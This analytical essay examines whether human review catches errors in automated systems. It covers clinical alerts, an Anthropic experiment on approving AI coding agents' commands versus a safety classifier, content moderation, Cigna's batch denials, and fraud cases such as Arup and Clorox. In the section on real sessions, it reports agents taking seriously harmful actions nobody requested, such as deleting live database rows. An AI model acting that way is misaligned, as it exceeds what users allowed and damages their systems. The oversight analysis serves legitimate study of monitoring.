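An override rate can also fall without anyone paying more attention. After one hospital retired irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. If they had been accepting 7 alerts in every 100, and the hospital removed 50 that they always dismissed, they would accept 7 of the remaining 50. The override rate would then be 86% even if the pharmacists behaved as before. Removing the alerts would still save them time.

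Researchers rarely define alert fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which was based on the number of alerts. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues point out that people who have stopped paying attention should treat all alerts much alike. Yet in one of the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, doctors overrode 85% of alerts about switching to a preferred drug but only 29% of warnings about duplicate prescriptions, so they were still distinguishing between kinds of alert. If they dismiss an important kind too often, they may be misjudging the risk, and showing them fewer alerts wouldn't correct that.

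Ray and colleagues propose to measure fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses below an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. They have not yet tested the measure, but it does at least require researchers to know which alerts deserved a response and to observe the same people, or comparable ones, more than once.

Evidence of harm is also limited. Only five of the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at clinical outcomes. Poly and colleagues also found five studies that did, and all five reported more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

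### When the machine checks the person

In a clinical alert system, a machine checks a doctor's decision. When laws and companies call for human review, most have in mind the reverse, a person checking a machine's decision, as a programmer does with a coding agent. In both cases the easiest response is to click and carry on, so the research on clinical alerts is a reasonable guide to how people treat frequent interruptions, but a poor guide to how much harm their inattention causes.

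A doctor who dismisses every alert provides the same care as one whose software has no alerts. A trained person who has thought about the patient still writes the order, and a pharmacist or nurse may catch a mistake later. A programmer who approves every prompt in effect lets the agent run unsupervised, and whether that is dangerous depends on how reliable the agent is.

Clinical alerts also carry more information than most permission prompts. A drug warning appears because something about the patient and the prescription triggered a rule, even if it turns out not to matter. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a prompt appears before most commands, risky or not, so it gives the programmer little reason to think that anything is wrong. Among clinical alerts, these prompts are most like the repeated reminders that doctors learn to dismiss.

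### One dangerous command

The experiment with 1,053 testers that Anthropic published in August 2026 comes closer to the question, because people were checking the machine. It also measured how they responded to a planted command that the researchers knew was dangerous, which an approval rate doesn't measure. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved the command. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

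The testers got worse as they answered more prompts. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. This is close to the evidence Ray and colleagues ask for, but it covers a single session, and a decline that disappears after a break would hardly count as sustained.

But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the testers' poor result. If testers had done as well throughout a session as they did early on, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Those 36 or so extra commands are less than 5% of the 794 by which the classifier beat them. Testers did poorly even early in a session, perhaps because they didn't understand the commands or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do any harm. They may also have brought a habit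 of clicking "yes" from other work, in which case the early figure already includes some habituation.

Because these refusal rates are low, an approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. If a reviewer refuses 5% of dangerous commands, their approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by at most 5%, and by less if they also refuse some harmless ones. Early in the session, an approval could lower the odds by up to 17%. When the classifier lets a command pass, the odds fall by almost 89%, provided that it seldom blocks harmless commands. Human approvals from late in a long session would therefore give an auditor almost no evidence that the commands were safe, even though a log full of them would look reassuring.

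We can't tell from the experiment which kind of fatigue caused the decline. Later in a session, testers had spent more time on the task, answered more prompts and seen the same box more often. People who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the group that saw the dangerous command late may have included more careless testers to begin with. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to vary the number of prompts in sessions of the same length, and also vary how similar the prompts looked.

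### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells the product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. It says that automatic checking lets the agent work unattended for longer, and that employees of business customers who use it ship about 25% more code changes. This motive doesn't make the numbers wrong, but Anthropic also chose the dangerous commands, and a classifier may recognize "clearly dangerous" commands more easily than ones whose danger depends on what the user meant.

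The comparison is also incomplete because Anthropic reported how many dangerous commands the testers and the classifier stopped, but not how many harmless ones they stopped by mistake. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic ran its classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. This suggests that the classifier did not reach 89% by blocking everything, though the two figures come from different tests and perhaps different versions of the classifier.

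That evaluation also shows how easily a classifier's developers can trade one error for the other. The classifier first runs a quick filter, then reasons more carefully about only the commands the filter flags. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the employees' actions and missed 1.8% of simulated attempts to leak data. The second step reduced the wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 5.7%. Because the August results don't include the share of harmless commands wrongly blocked, nobody can tell how much of the gap between the testers and the classifier came from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to block commands. Given the size of the gap, better judgement probably explains most of it.

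Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Of the sessions in which people approved the actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checking.

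Unlike the participants in the experiment, the people in these sessions were working on their own projects and had something to lose. But they were not randomly assigned to a mode. Programmers who handle live databases may prefer to approve each step because their work is riskier, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm whichever mode they used. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems more readily flagged harmless sessions that used automatic checking, the percentage of harmful sessions in that mode would fall, making automatic checking look safer than it is. Finally, the grades came from a model used by a company that was about to change the default.

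There is fairly strong evidence that the classifier beats an inattentive reviewer, but only weak evidence about how it compares with an attentive one. The testers may resemble many users answering their hundredth prompt of the day, but not an engineer who will have to repair whatever the agent breaks.

### Actions and plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of single requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely. Both figures come from the same product, and general tiredness or indifference would presumably affect both kinds of request, so it probably doesn't explain the gap alone.

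However, a plan contains many steps, and a user can reject it because of any one of them. If users objected to 3% of steps, and their objections were independent, they would reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if they looked at each step no more closely than an ordinary prompt. Users probably also reject plans for different reasons than they reject prompts. They may have thought of a better approach or described the task badly, and neither has much to do with danger. Nobody has reported planting a dangerous step in a plan to see how many users would find it.

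There are still good reasons to expect users to pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts. Plans come less often, and they describe what the agent intends to do, which the user knows something about. A single command in the middle of a task may make no sense without the twenty before it. If this matters more than frequency, the trouble with permission prompts is partly that users have to judge commands they don't understand, and they would do it badly even if the prompts came once a day.

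The 97% approval rate is no better a measure of fatigue than the clinical override rate. It was 93% in Anthropic's earlier evaluation, and it may have risen because users have become less careful, the agent has become more reliable, or a different group of people now uses the prompts.

### Turning the prompts off

People who are tired of approval requests can also stop them from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. At some point, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

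Experiments that force everyone to answer prompts leave out users who no longer see them, as do approval rates, which count only the prompts people still see. For a large share of users, the alternative to automatic checking was no check at all, probably partly because they had been prompted so often.

A rule that allows certain commands in advance can still involve careful human judgement. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes how such rules move that judgement from the time of the action to the time someone grants permission. It recommends making each grant revocable and limiting it to a specific command or resource. A programmer who thinks for five minutes about one narrow rule may do more for safety than one who glances at the same command fifty times. AWS advises against rules without limits, which remove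 oversight from a whole class of operations.

### What Amazon's security staff say

According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, said that people who approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The testers in Anthropic's experiment also got worse, but they weren't doing a good job even at the start.

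Brandwine's explanation is the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. A nurse in an emergency room responds to every alarm on the first day. After weeks of false alarms, the nurse responds to fewer and eventually misses a real emergency. This resembles habituation, but people learn from the lack of consequences rather than from seeing the same box repeatedly. A break would help little, because a rested nurse still remembers that the last hundred alarms were false. A new design might not help for long either if the alarms were no more reliable.

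Ancker and colleagues mention a related pattern, probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as they expect them to be real. If one alarm in ten is real, they respond to one in ten. A person who can't tell real alarms from false ones will catch only a tenth of the real ones. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, such a reviewer will approve almost everything, including almost every dangerous command.

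AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* warns that if people have to approve every action, approval becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate", and liability shifts to reviewers whom the organisation has put in a position to fail. AWS would reserve human decisions for actions with serious consequences, such as financial transactions, changes to valuable data and messages that send sensitive information outside. The guide also attributes rubber-stamping to a lack of information, since even alert reviewers can't properly review a proposed action if they aren't shown the reasons for it or its likely effects.

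These are the views of people who run such systems, not measurements, and AWS sells a platform for running agents. They concern approving every action, not human review in general. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon itself added senior engineer reviews of AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents in which it lost orders and revenue. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer caused it by following inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal page.

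The two positions are compatible. A senior engineer who examines a proposed change has more context than a programmer answering a prompt, and more reason to object. But as AI writes more of the code, senior engineers will have more changes to review, and they too could start approving them without examining them.

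## What is review worth when each case gets seconds?

A rested, willing and well-trained reviewer can still miss almost every error if the job allows no time to look. This differs from alert fatigue, in which reviewers get worse as a session goes on and may recover after a break. Someone with two seconds per case does as badly on the first case as on the last. Only more time per case would help, and managers control that by deciding how many people to hire and how many cases each person must clear.

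### One reviewer's day

Suppose a reviewer spends seven hours of an eight-hour shift reviewing, or 25,200 seconds, and reads four words a second, an ordinary pace for easy text.

| Cases per shift | Seconds per case | Words the reviewer can read | What that covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 504 | 2,000 | A short file and the relevant rules |
| 400 | 63 | 250 | A minute of video, or a post with some of the discussion around it |
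| 1,000 | 25 | 100 | One longish comment |
| 2,500 | 10 | 40 | One short comment |
| 21,000 | 1.2 | 5 | A name and a code |

If opening a case and recording a decision takes five seconds, a reviewer with ten seconds per case can read only about 20 words, which leaves no time to think.

A reviewer can meet a quota that is too high in two ways. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example, who corrects 50% of a machine's errors and spoils 2% of its correct answers, needs a minute to examine a case properly but has ten seconds. One option is to examine every sixth case and approve the rest unread. The catch rate and the false override rate then both fall to a sixth of what they were, so the ratio between them stays the same. Review still does more good than harm wherever it did before, but the net benefit is only a sixth as large. If the machine is wrong in 10% of 10,000 cases, proper review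 of every case would reduce the errors from 1,000 to 680, while examining every sixth case would reduce them only to about 947.

The other option is to spend ten seconds on every case, which can be worse. If hasty reading lowers the catch rate to 30% and raises the false override rate to 5%, the reviewer corrects 300 errors but makes 450 correct answers wrong. That leaves 1,150 errors, more than the machine made alone. Under either option, the records would list all 10,000 cases as reviewed by a person.

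Quotas also discourage objections. If approving a case takes ten seconds and objecting takes three minutes because the reviewer has to give reasons, each objection takes as long as 18 approvals. A reviewer who has fallen behind can catch up by agreeing with the machine. The targets for debt notices in Australia's Robodebt system created a similar incentive.

### How a post reaches a moderator

Large websites receive far more posts than their staff can read, so software usually makes the first decision. A classifier estimates how likely each post is to break the rules. The site may let the software act alone when that estimate is very high or very low, and queue uncertain cases for a moderator, along with posts that users have reported. The moderator compares the post with the site's policy and decides. On many sites, the person who posted it can then appeal.

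*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) describes a version that the company OpenWeb runs for the comment sections of news sites. The system publishes comments that look acceptable, and a moderator checks them afterwards. It holds comments that look doubtful until a moderator approves them. Moderators therefore have veto power over the first kind of comment and release power over the second.

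The size of the queue determines how long a moderator can spend on each post:

seconds per post = moderators × seconds per shift / posts in the queue

YouTube users upload more than 20 million videos a day, according to ForkLog's *Content Moderators Report 80% Error Rate in AI Systems* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Watching one minute of each would take about 47,600 moderators, each reviewing for seven hours a day. If a classifier sent only 1% of the videos to people, 476 moderators would be enough. If the site became more cautious and sent 6%, the same 476 people would have ten seconds for each video. The site could tell the public that people review six times as many videos, even though they watch no more footage than before.

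AI tools meant to save moderators time can also take up their time. Bloomberg spoke to 13 professional moderators, and 12 said AI had made their work harder. One at TikTok estimated that the AI program was wrong about 70% of the time, and described having to correct its labels by hand. Another, at a firm in Kazakhstan, put the error rate at 80% and said moderators there no longer looked at the AI's suggestions. Thirteen people are too few to show what is typical, and these are impressions rather than measurements. But under a fixed quota, any time moderators spend correcting labels leaves less for judging posts.

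### What moderators put back

Some of the best evidence that human moderators correct machines comes from Reddit, where volunteers run communities called subreddits with the help of bots. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 subreddits over the five years to November 2022. Bots made 44% of these decisions. About one in seven (13.5%) belonged to a disputed case, in which two or more moderators, human or bot, made opposite decisions about the same content.

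In 87% of the disputes, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision. Usually the bot had removed a comment and the person restored it. Many of the bots only matched keywords. One removed a comment for the word "entrenched" because "tren" was on a list meant to catch discussion of transgender topics.

However, Alipour and colleagues also report that only 46% of disputed decisions came from cases involving a bot, which is hard to reconcile with the 87%. Even if every dispute had involved a bot, moderators could have reversed at most about 15% of the bots' decisions, because each reversal takes at least two decisions, the bot's and the person's. The other 85% were not necessarily right, since a case counts as undisputed when a bot removes a harmless comment and no moderator ever looks at it.

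The study treats the last decision in each case as the correct one. This assumption has some support, because when one human moderator overruled another, the second was more experienced, though only by 51 days on average. The subreddits had all chosen to publish their moderation logs, and most dealt with politics or other controversial subjects, so disputes may be less common elsewhere.

These results show that people can improve on keyword filters, but not that they would improve on a modern language model. The comments that people restored after a bot had removed them tended to be easy cases. A model that predicted the final decision from the text alone rated them as clearer than comments on which human moderators had made undisputed decisions. A better classifier might not have removed them.

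### Who decides what counts as an error?

A reversal improves a decision only if the first answer was wrong, and in moderation people often disagree about that. Barnoy compared three sets of judgements on ten real AOL comments, two each for violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual explicitness and doxxing (revealing someone's private information). OpenWeb's AI treated seven of the ten as publishable, professional moderators published five, and 863 registered users chose to publish 66% of them on average.

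The AI and the professionals agreed on six of the ten comments, which is barely better than chance. Two judges who picked seven and five comments to publish at random would agree on about five. The professionals blocked three comments that the AI had published and released one that it had held. Most users sided with the AI on the three blocked comments and split almost evenly on the one the professionals released.

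The catch rate and the false override rate depend on whose judgement counts as correct. If the standard is the company's policy, and the professionals applied it correctly, human review fixed four errors among ten comments, but if the standard is the majority of users, review changed three correct decisions to wrong ones and made no clear difference to the fourth. In 35% of their decisions to publish, users agreed that the comment was bad but not that it should be removed, saying, for example, that it was toxic but not toxic enough.

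Ten comments are far too few to estimate how often moderators and AI disagree, and OpenWeb, which sells the system, ran the user survey. But a larger sample wouldn't settle whether to use the moderators' standard or the users'. Professional moderators have to apply a policy and protect a publisher, and users don't have to do either.

### When reviewers have a minute or two

Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, report the strongest result for human moderators. They work for Zefr, which helps advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable videos. Professional reviewers and six AI models classified 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, each for one type of content: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; or material for children, which some advertisers must avoid.

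The study uses three common measures. Precision is the share of flagged videos that really contained the content in question. Recall is the share of videos with that content that the reviewer or model flagged. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one score:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, so flagging every video doesn't produce a good score. The mistake counts below are estimates based on the reported scores and the number of videos that contained the content (823) and that didn't (677).

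| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unsuitable videos missed | Suitable videos flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 25 | 16 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 16 | 154 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 41 | 117 | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 140 | 44 | $419 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash missed slightly fewer unsuitable videos than the human reviewers did, but it performed worse overall because it wrongly flagged almost ten times as many suitable ones. For instance, it classified a video titled "grass dealer", about a lawn care company, as drug content.

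A firm could save money by having people check only the roughly 960 videos that Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged. If they judged these as accurately as before, and their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, they would clear about 150 of the 154 false alarms but also release about 24 unsuitable videos. That would leave about 44 mistakes, compared with 170 for the model alone and 41 for people reviewing everything. Checking the flagged videos would be worthwhile unless releasing an unsuitable video did more than about six times as much harm as blocking a suitable one.

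The reviewers had much more time than a quota of thousands of cases would allow. They watched up to the first minute of each video, and their work cost about 65 cents per video. At $20 an hour, that would pay for just under two minutes per video, or about 215 videos in a seven-hour day. The study didn't vary the time limit, so it can't show how quickly accuracy would fall if reviewers had less time.

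There are also reasons to think 0.98 is too high. A senior colleague at the same company measured the reviewers' accuracy by checking a sample of their work. If the colleague could see the original answers, they may have missed some mistakes, as a nurse can when another nurse says what dose to expect. The models, by contrast, were scored against labels from the company's own reviewers. Zefr also has a commercial interest in the result. In The Register's *Humans make better content cops than AI, but cost 40x more* (2025), its chief AI officer said that combining people and AI was the most effective and economical approach for this kind of work.

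The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better. But a good score on one kind of moderation doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Alipour and colleagues tested six models, including the more recent GPT-5 Mini, on 24,000 Reddit cases, half of them approvals and half removals. The best model, a version of Meta's Llama, got an average F1 of 0.61 when predicting undisputed human decisions. When human moderators had disagreed, it got about 0.51, close to the roughly 0.5 that guessing would score.

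Part of the difference is that the question of whether a video shows alcohol has a fairly definite answer, whereas moderation decisions on Reddit depend partly on each subreddit's customs. The Reddit test was also harder than it needed to be because the models saw only a single comment and the community's rules. Moderators sometimes remove a comment because of the discussion around it.

### 300,000 denials in two months

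Many American states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled some of these reviews. Cigna had a "procedure-to-diagnosis" (PxDx) list of the tests and treatments it would accept for particular conditions. Software picked out claims that didn't match the list, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did this without opening the patients' files, and one of the doctors said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

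According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period. Even working eight hours a day on nothing else, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds for each.

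Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that patients had already received the care, so the reviews affected only who paid. When patients sued, Cigna (2024) called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and told the court that PxDx checks whether a patient's plan covers certain treatments. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

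Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected that only 5% would. If people with good claims were no more likely to appeal than others, appeals could correct at most 5% of the wrongful denials, even if every justified appeal succeeded. Some justified appeals fail at first. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previous record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

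### Is pushing the button a decision?

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a federal judge in the Eastern District of California considered whether such a signature is enough. The plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because medical directors approved or denied the claims. The judge ruled that this reading contradicted the plans' wording, because the algorithm would decide and the medical director would only push a button. He also wrote that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

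At that stage the judge had to accept most of the patients' factual claims as true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling did not find that Cigna had done these things. Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not been used on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Those three offered no evidence in reply, so they could not challenge the process. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the denied benefits, but let them try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025).

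The rest of the case continues. In August 2026 the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), proposing to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. A separate lawsuit against UnitedHealth over its nH Predict algorithm has survived a major challenge, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

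### Finding errors or supplying a signature

Zefr's reviewers and Cigna's doctors were both supposed to catch software's mistakes, but their employers needed different things from them. Zefr's customers pay for accurate labels, so a reviewer who stops looking makes the product worse, and a senior colleague may notice. Cigna needed a doctor's name on each denial, and got it whether or not the doctor had read anything. If a doctor had found a wrongful denial, Cigna or the employer whose plan it ran would have had to pay the claim.

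Every month, Cigna's medical directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. At 1.2 seconds per case, a doctor could have signed 250 denials in the five minutes spent reading one patient's file. ProPublica doesn't report that Cigna punished slow doctors, but nothing in its account suggests that Cigna rewarded doctors for finding mistakes.

A reasonable argument for the system is that a doctor can think carefully about which conditions justify a test, put them in a list, and apply it to thousands of similar claims. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, said it identified claims the company had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would be inefficient. If 99% of the denials were right, a doctor who spent five minutes on each would need more than eight hours, on average, to find one mistake, or about 25 minutes if only 80%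 were right.

But a company can't learn which of these is true from doctors who sign everything, because they will overturn almost nothing whether the list is good or bad. It would have to examine a sample of claims properly. If the list proved reliable, the honest course would be to say that software makes the decision, and to change the plans that promise a doctor will.

The signature may even have led to more denials. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test that it had been paying for without review to the list. It estimated that the change would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Cigna added the test, but if each of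 those denials had required a proper review, the reviews would probably have cost more than they saved.

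## When is the reviewer an attacker's way in?

Cigna's doctors were in a hurry, but nobody was trying to trick them. In fraud prevention, criminals profit from staff mistakes and can study a company's checks and try again if an attempt fails. The damage they can do depends largely on what the staff they reach have the power to do.

Companies that take payments usually screen them automatically first. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large online retailer whose model gives each order a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves orders that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). The rest go to fraud analysts, along with a few others that the retailer's own rules pick out. Analysts look at details such as the addresses,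 goods, device and card history, then approve the order, reject it, or pass it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

Companies also need support staff, because automatic checks sometimes lock out legitimate users. Depending on the company, these staff may be able to reset a password, look up a customer's records or release a payment. A support agent may have to talk to the criminal, whereas an analyst usually sees only an order's records.

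### Arup, Clorox and Coinbase

Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious but set the doubts aside and joined a video call with people who appeared to be the officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million ($25.6 million).

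According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator that does not name Arup, the police believed the fraudsters had recorded the call in advance, using public videos of the officer. The employee would therefore have had no real conversation with anyone. The Standard reports that the employee only had to briefly introduce themselves before the "CFO" issued instructions and abruptly ended the meeting. The fraudsters sent further instructions by instant message, and the employee paid the money into five local bank accounts within a week. The fraud came to light about a week later, when the employee contacted head office.

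Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, says in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that the attackers compromised none of the company's systems. They needed only an employee who could send money. The missing check was a call to head office on a number the fraudsters had not supplied.

More approvals might not have helped. If the employee had had an independent 20% chance of spotting the fraud at each of the 15 transfers, they would have spotted it at least once about 96% of the time. But the employee made all 15 under the same false belief, so the chances were not independent. A second approver in the same office might have shared that belief, because the fraudsters had also contacted the employee's colleagues and, according to the police, deceived them too.

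Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued its contractor Cognizant in July 2025 over an attack in August 2023. It alleges that a criminal twice called the IT help desk that Cognizant ran, posing as the same employee both times. The help desk allegedly gave the caller passwords and reset the extra login step that protects an account if someone steals its password. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes a transcript from the lawsuit in which the caller says they have no password and the agent offers to provide one.

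*Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (Today's General Counsel) reports that help-desk staff were supposed to verify callers through Clorox's own identity system and notify the relevant people after every password reset. If Clorox's account is right, agents could still reset a password without verifying the caller. Clorox puts the damage at $380 million, including more than $49 million for repairs and hundreds of millions in lost revenue (Business Today, 2025). Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably.

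This is a simple case of release power, because a person let in someone the login system had correctly shut out for not having a password.

Criminals bribed support agents outside the United States to copy customers' records from Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. In its notice in the State of Maine's *Data Breach Notifications*, Coinbase attributed the breach to "insider wrongdoing" and reported that it affected 69,461 people. The breach began on 26 December 2024, and Coinbase discovered it on 11 May 2025, when the criminals demanded $20 million to keep the data private. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. A former agent had been arrested in India by December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

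These agents could not move anyone's money or see passwords. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* tells customers that the stolen records might include addresses, account balances, past transactions and images of identity documents. With the stolen records, criminals posed as Coinbase employees and persuaded customers to transfer their cryptocurrency (Fortune, 2025). In this case, the power to view records helped criminals reach people who could make payments themselves, even though it seems much safer than the power to release a payment.

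Coinbase paid $311.2 million in 2025 to reimburse customers and cover legal costs, according to the annual report reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). That is about $4,500 for each person whose data the agents took, although many of those people presumably lost nothing.

Coinbase lacked a limit on which records an agent could open. It had caught and dismissed some agents for looking at data they did not need for their jobs, but it recognised the incidents as part of a single campaign only after the ransom demand. It has since added identity checks for large withdrawals from flagged accounts, and warnings about scams. The identity checks may stop a thief who has broken into an account, but a customer deceived by a scammer will pass them.

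| Case | Power the attackers used | Missing check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup | Sending company money | Confirming the request with head office through a separate channel | $25.6 million lost |
| Clorox (as alleged) | Resetting passwords and login steps | Verifying who was calling | $380 million claimed |
| Coinbase | Viewing customers' records | Limiting agents to the records their work required | $311.2 million paid in 2025 |

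None of these people was reviewing an AI's decision. The cases show how attackers use powers that reviewers of AI systems may also hold, but not how often attackers succeed, because companies seldom publicise the attempts that their staff stop. They also don't show that software would have done better in the same jobs, since an automated help desk that reset passwords for anyone who asked would have been just as vulnerable.

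### How much fraud needs a deepfake?

Deception made up about 48% of all recorded crime in Hong Kong in the first half of 2025, with 20,760 cases, 4.3% more than a year earlier, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9* of October 2025. Very few cases seem to involve deepfakes. The Government told legislators that the police had received reports of only three such frauds from January to November 2024, although victims may not always realise that a voice or face was fake. Training staff only to spot deepfakes would therefore leave them unprepared for most fraud.

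IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (October 2026) reported that criminals had impersonated a company's chairman on WhatsApp and persuaded its chief executive to transfer $36.3 million, more than Arup lost, for an acquisition that did not exist. The victim's seniority did not prevent the fraud and may have made it easier, since few employees can question a chief executive's payment.

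A month later, IBTimes UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud* (2026) described charges in New York over AI-generated impersonations of executives and lawyers. The alleged victims include companies, hospitals and banks, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), which appears to cover the same case with the amount in Australian dollars.

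### What fraud analysts add

Analysts who review orders are harder to pressure. Two experiments with the same three professional analysts measured how well they reviewed real orders that the retailer's model was unsure about. The analysts first saw only the details of each order, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six details that had influenced the score most.

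In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave the analysts a sample in which half the orders were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the real proportion, 15%, and also let analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague. The ranges in the table cover three methods of generating explanations.

| Information shown | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Genuine orders rejected | Seconds per order |
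|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50% fraud (2021)** | | | | |
| Order details only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
| With score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| With score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 10–13% | 43–50 |
| **15% fraud (2022)** | | | | |
| Order details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79 |
| With score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51 |
| With score and explanation | 81–83% | 38–41% | 8–12% | 58–67 |

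The score made analysts faster in both experiments, but in 2021 it also reduced their accuracy to about chance. In 2022 it made them more accurate, almost entirely because they rejected fewer genuine orders, but they still missed half of the fraud.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial 50% fraud rate in 2021 may have misled the analysts, who were used to much less fraud. The different mix of orders can't explain the reversal by itself. If only 15% of the 2021 orders had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught the same share of fraudulent orders and rejected the same share of legitimate ones, the score would still have lowered their accuracy, from about 77% to 72%. The analysts must have used the score differently in 2022, or the reversal was partly due to chance, since the 2021 figures with and without the score come from only 200 orders each. In both experiments the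 analysts saw the score only after working without it, so practice might explain some of the improvement in 2022.

In 2022 the explanations slowed the analysts down without significantly improving their decisions, and explanations made of randomly chosen details did about as well as real ones. Yet analysts felt surer with the real ones. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions when they saw only the score, and of up to 36% when they also saw an explanation. A manager who relied on the analysts' opinion of the explanations could easily have been misled about whether they were useful.

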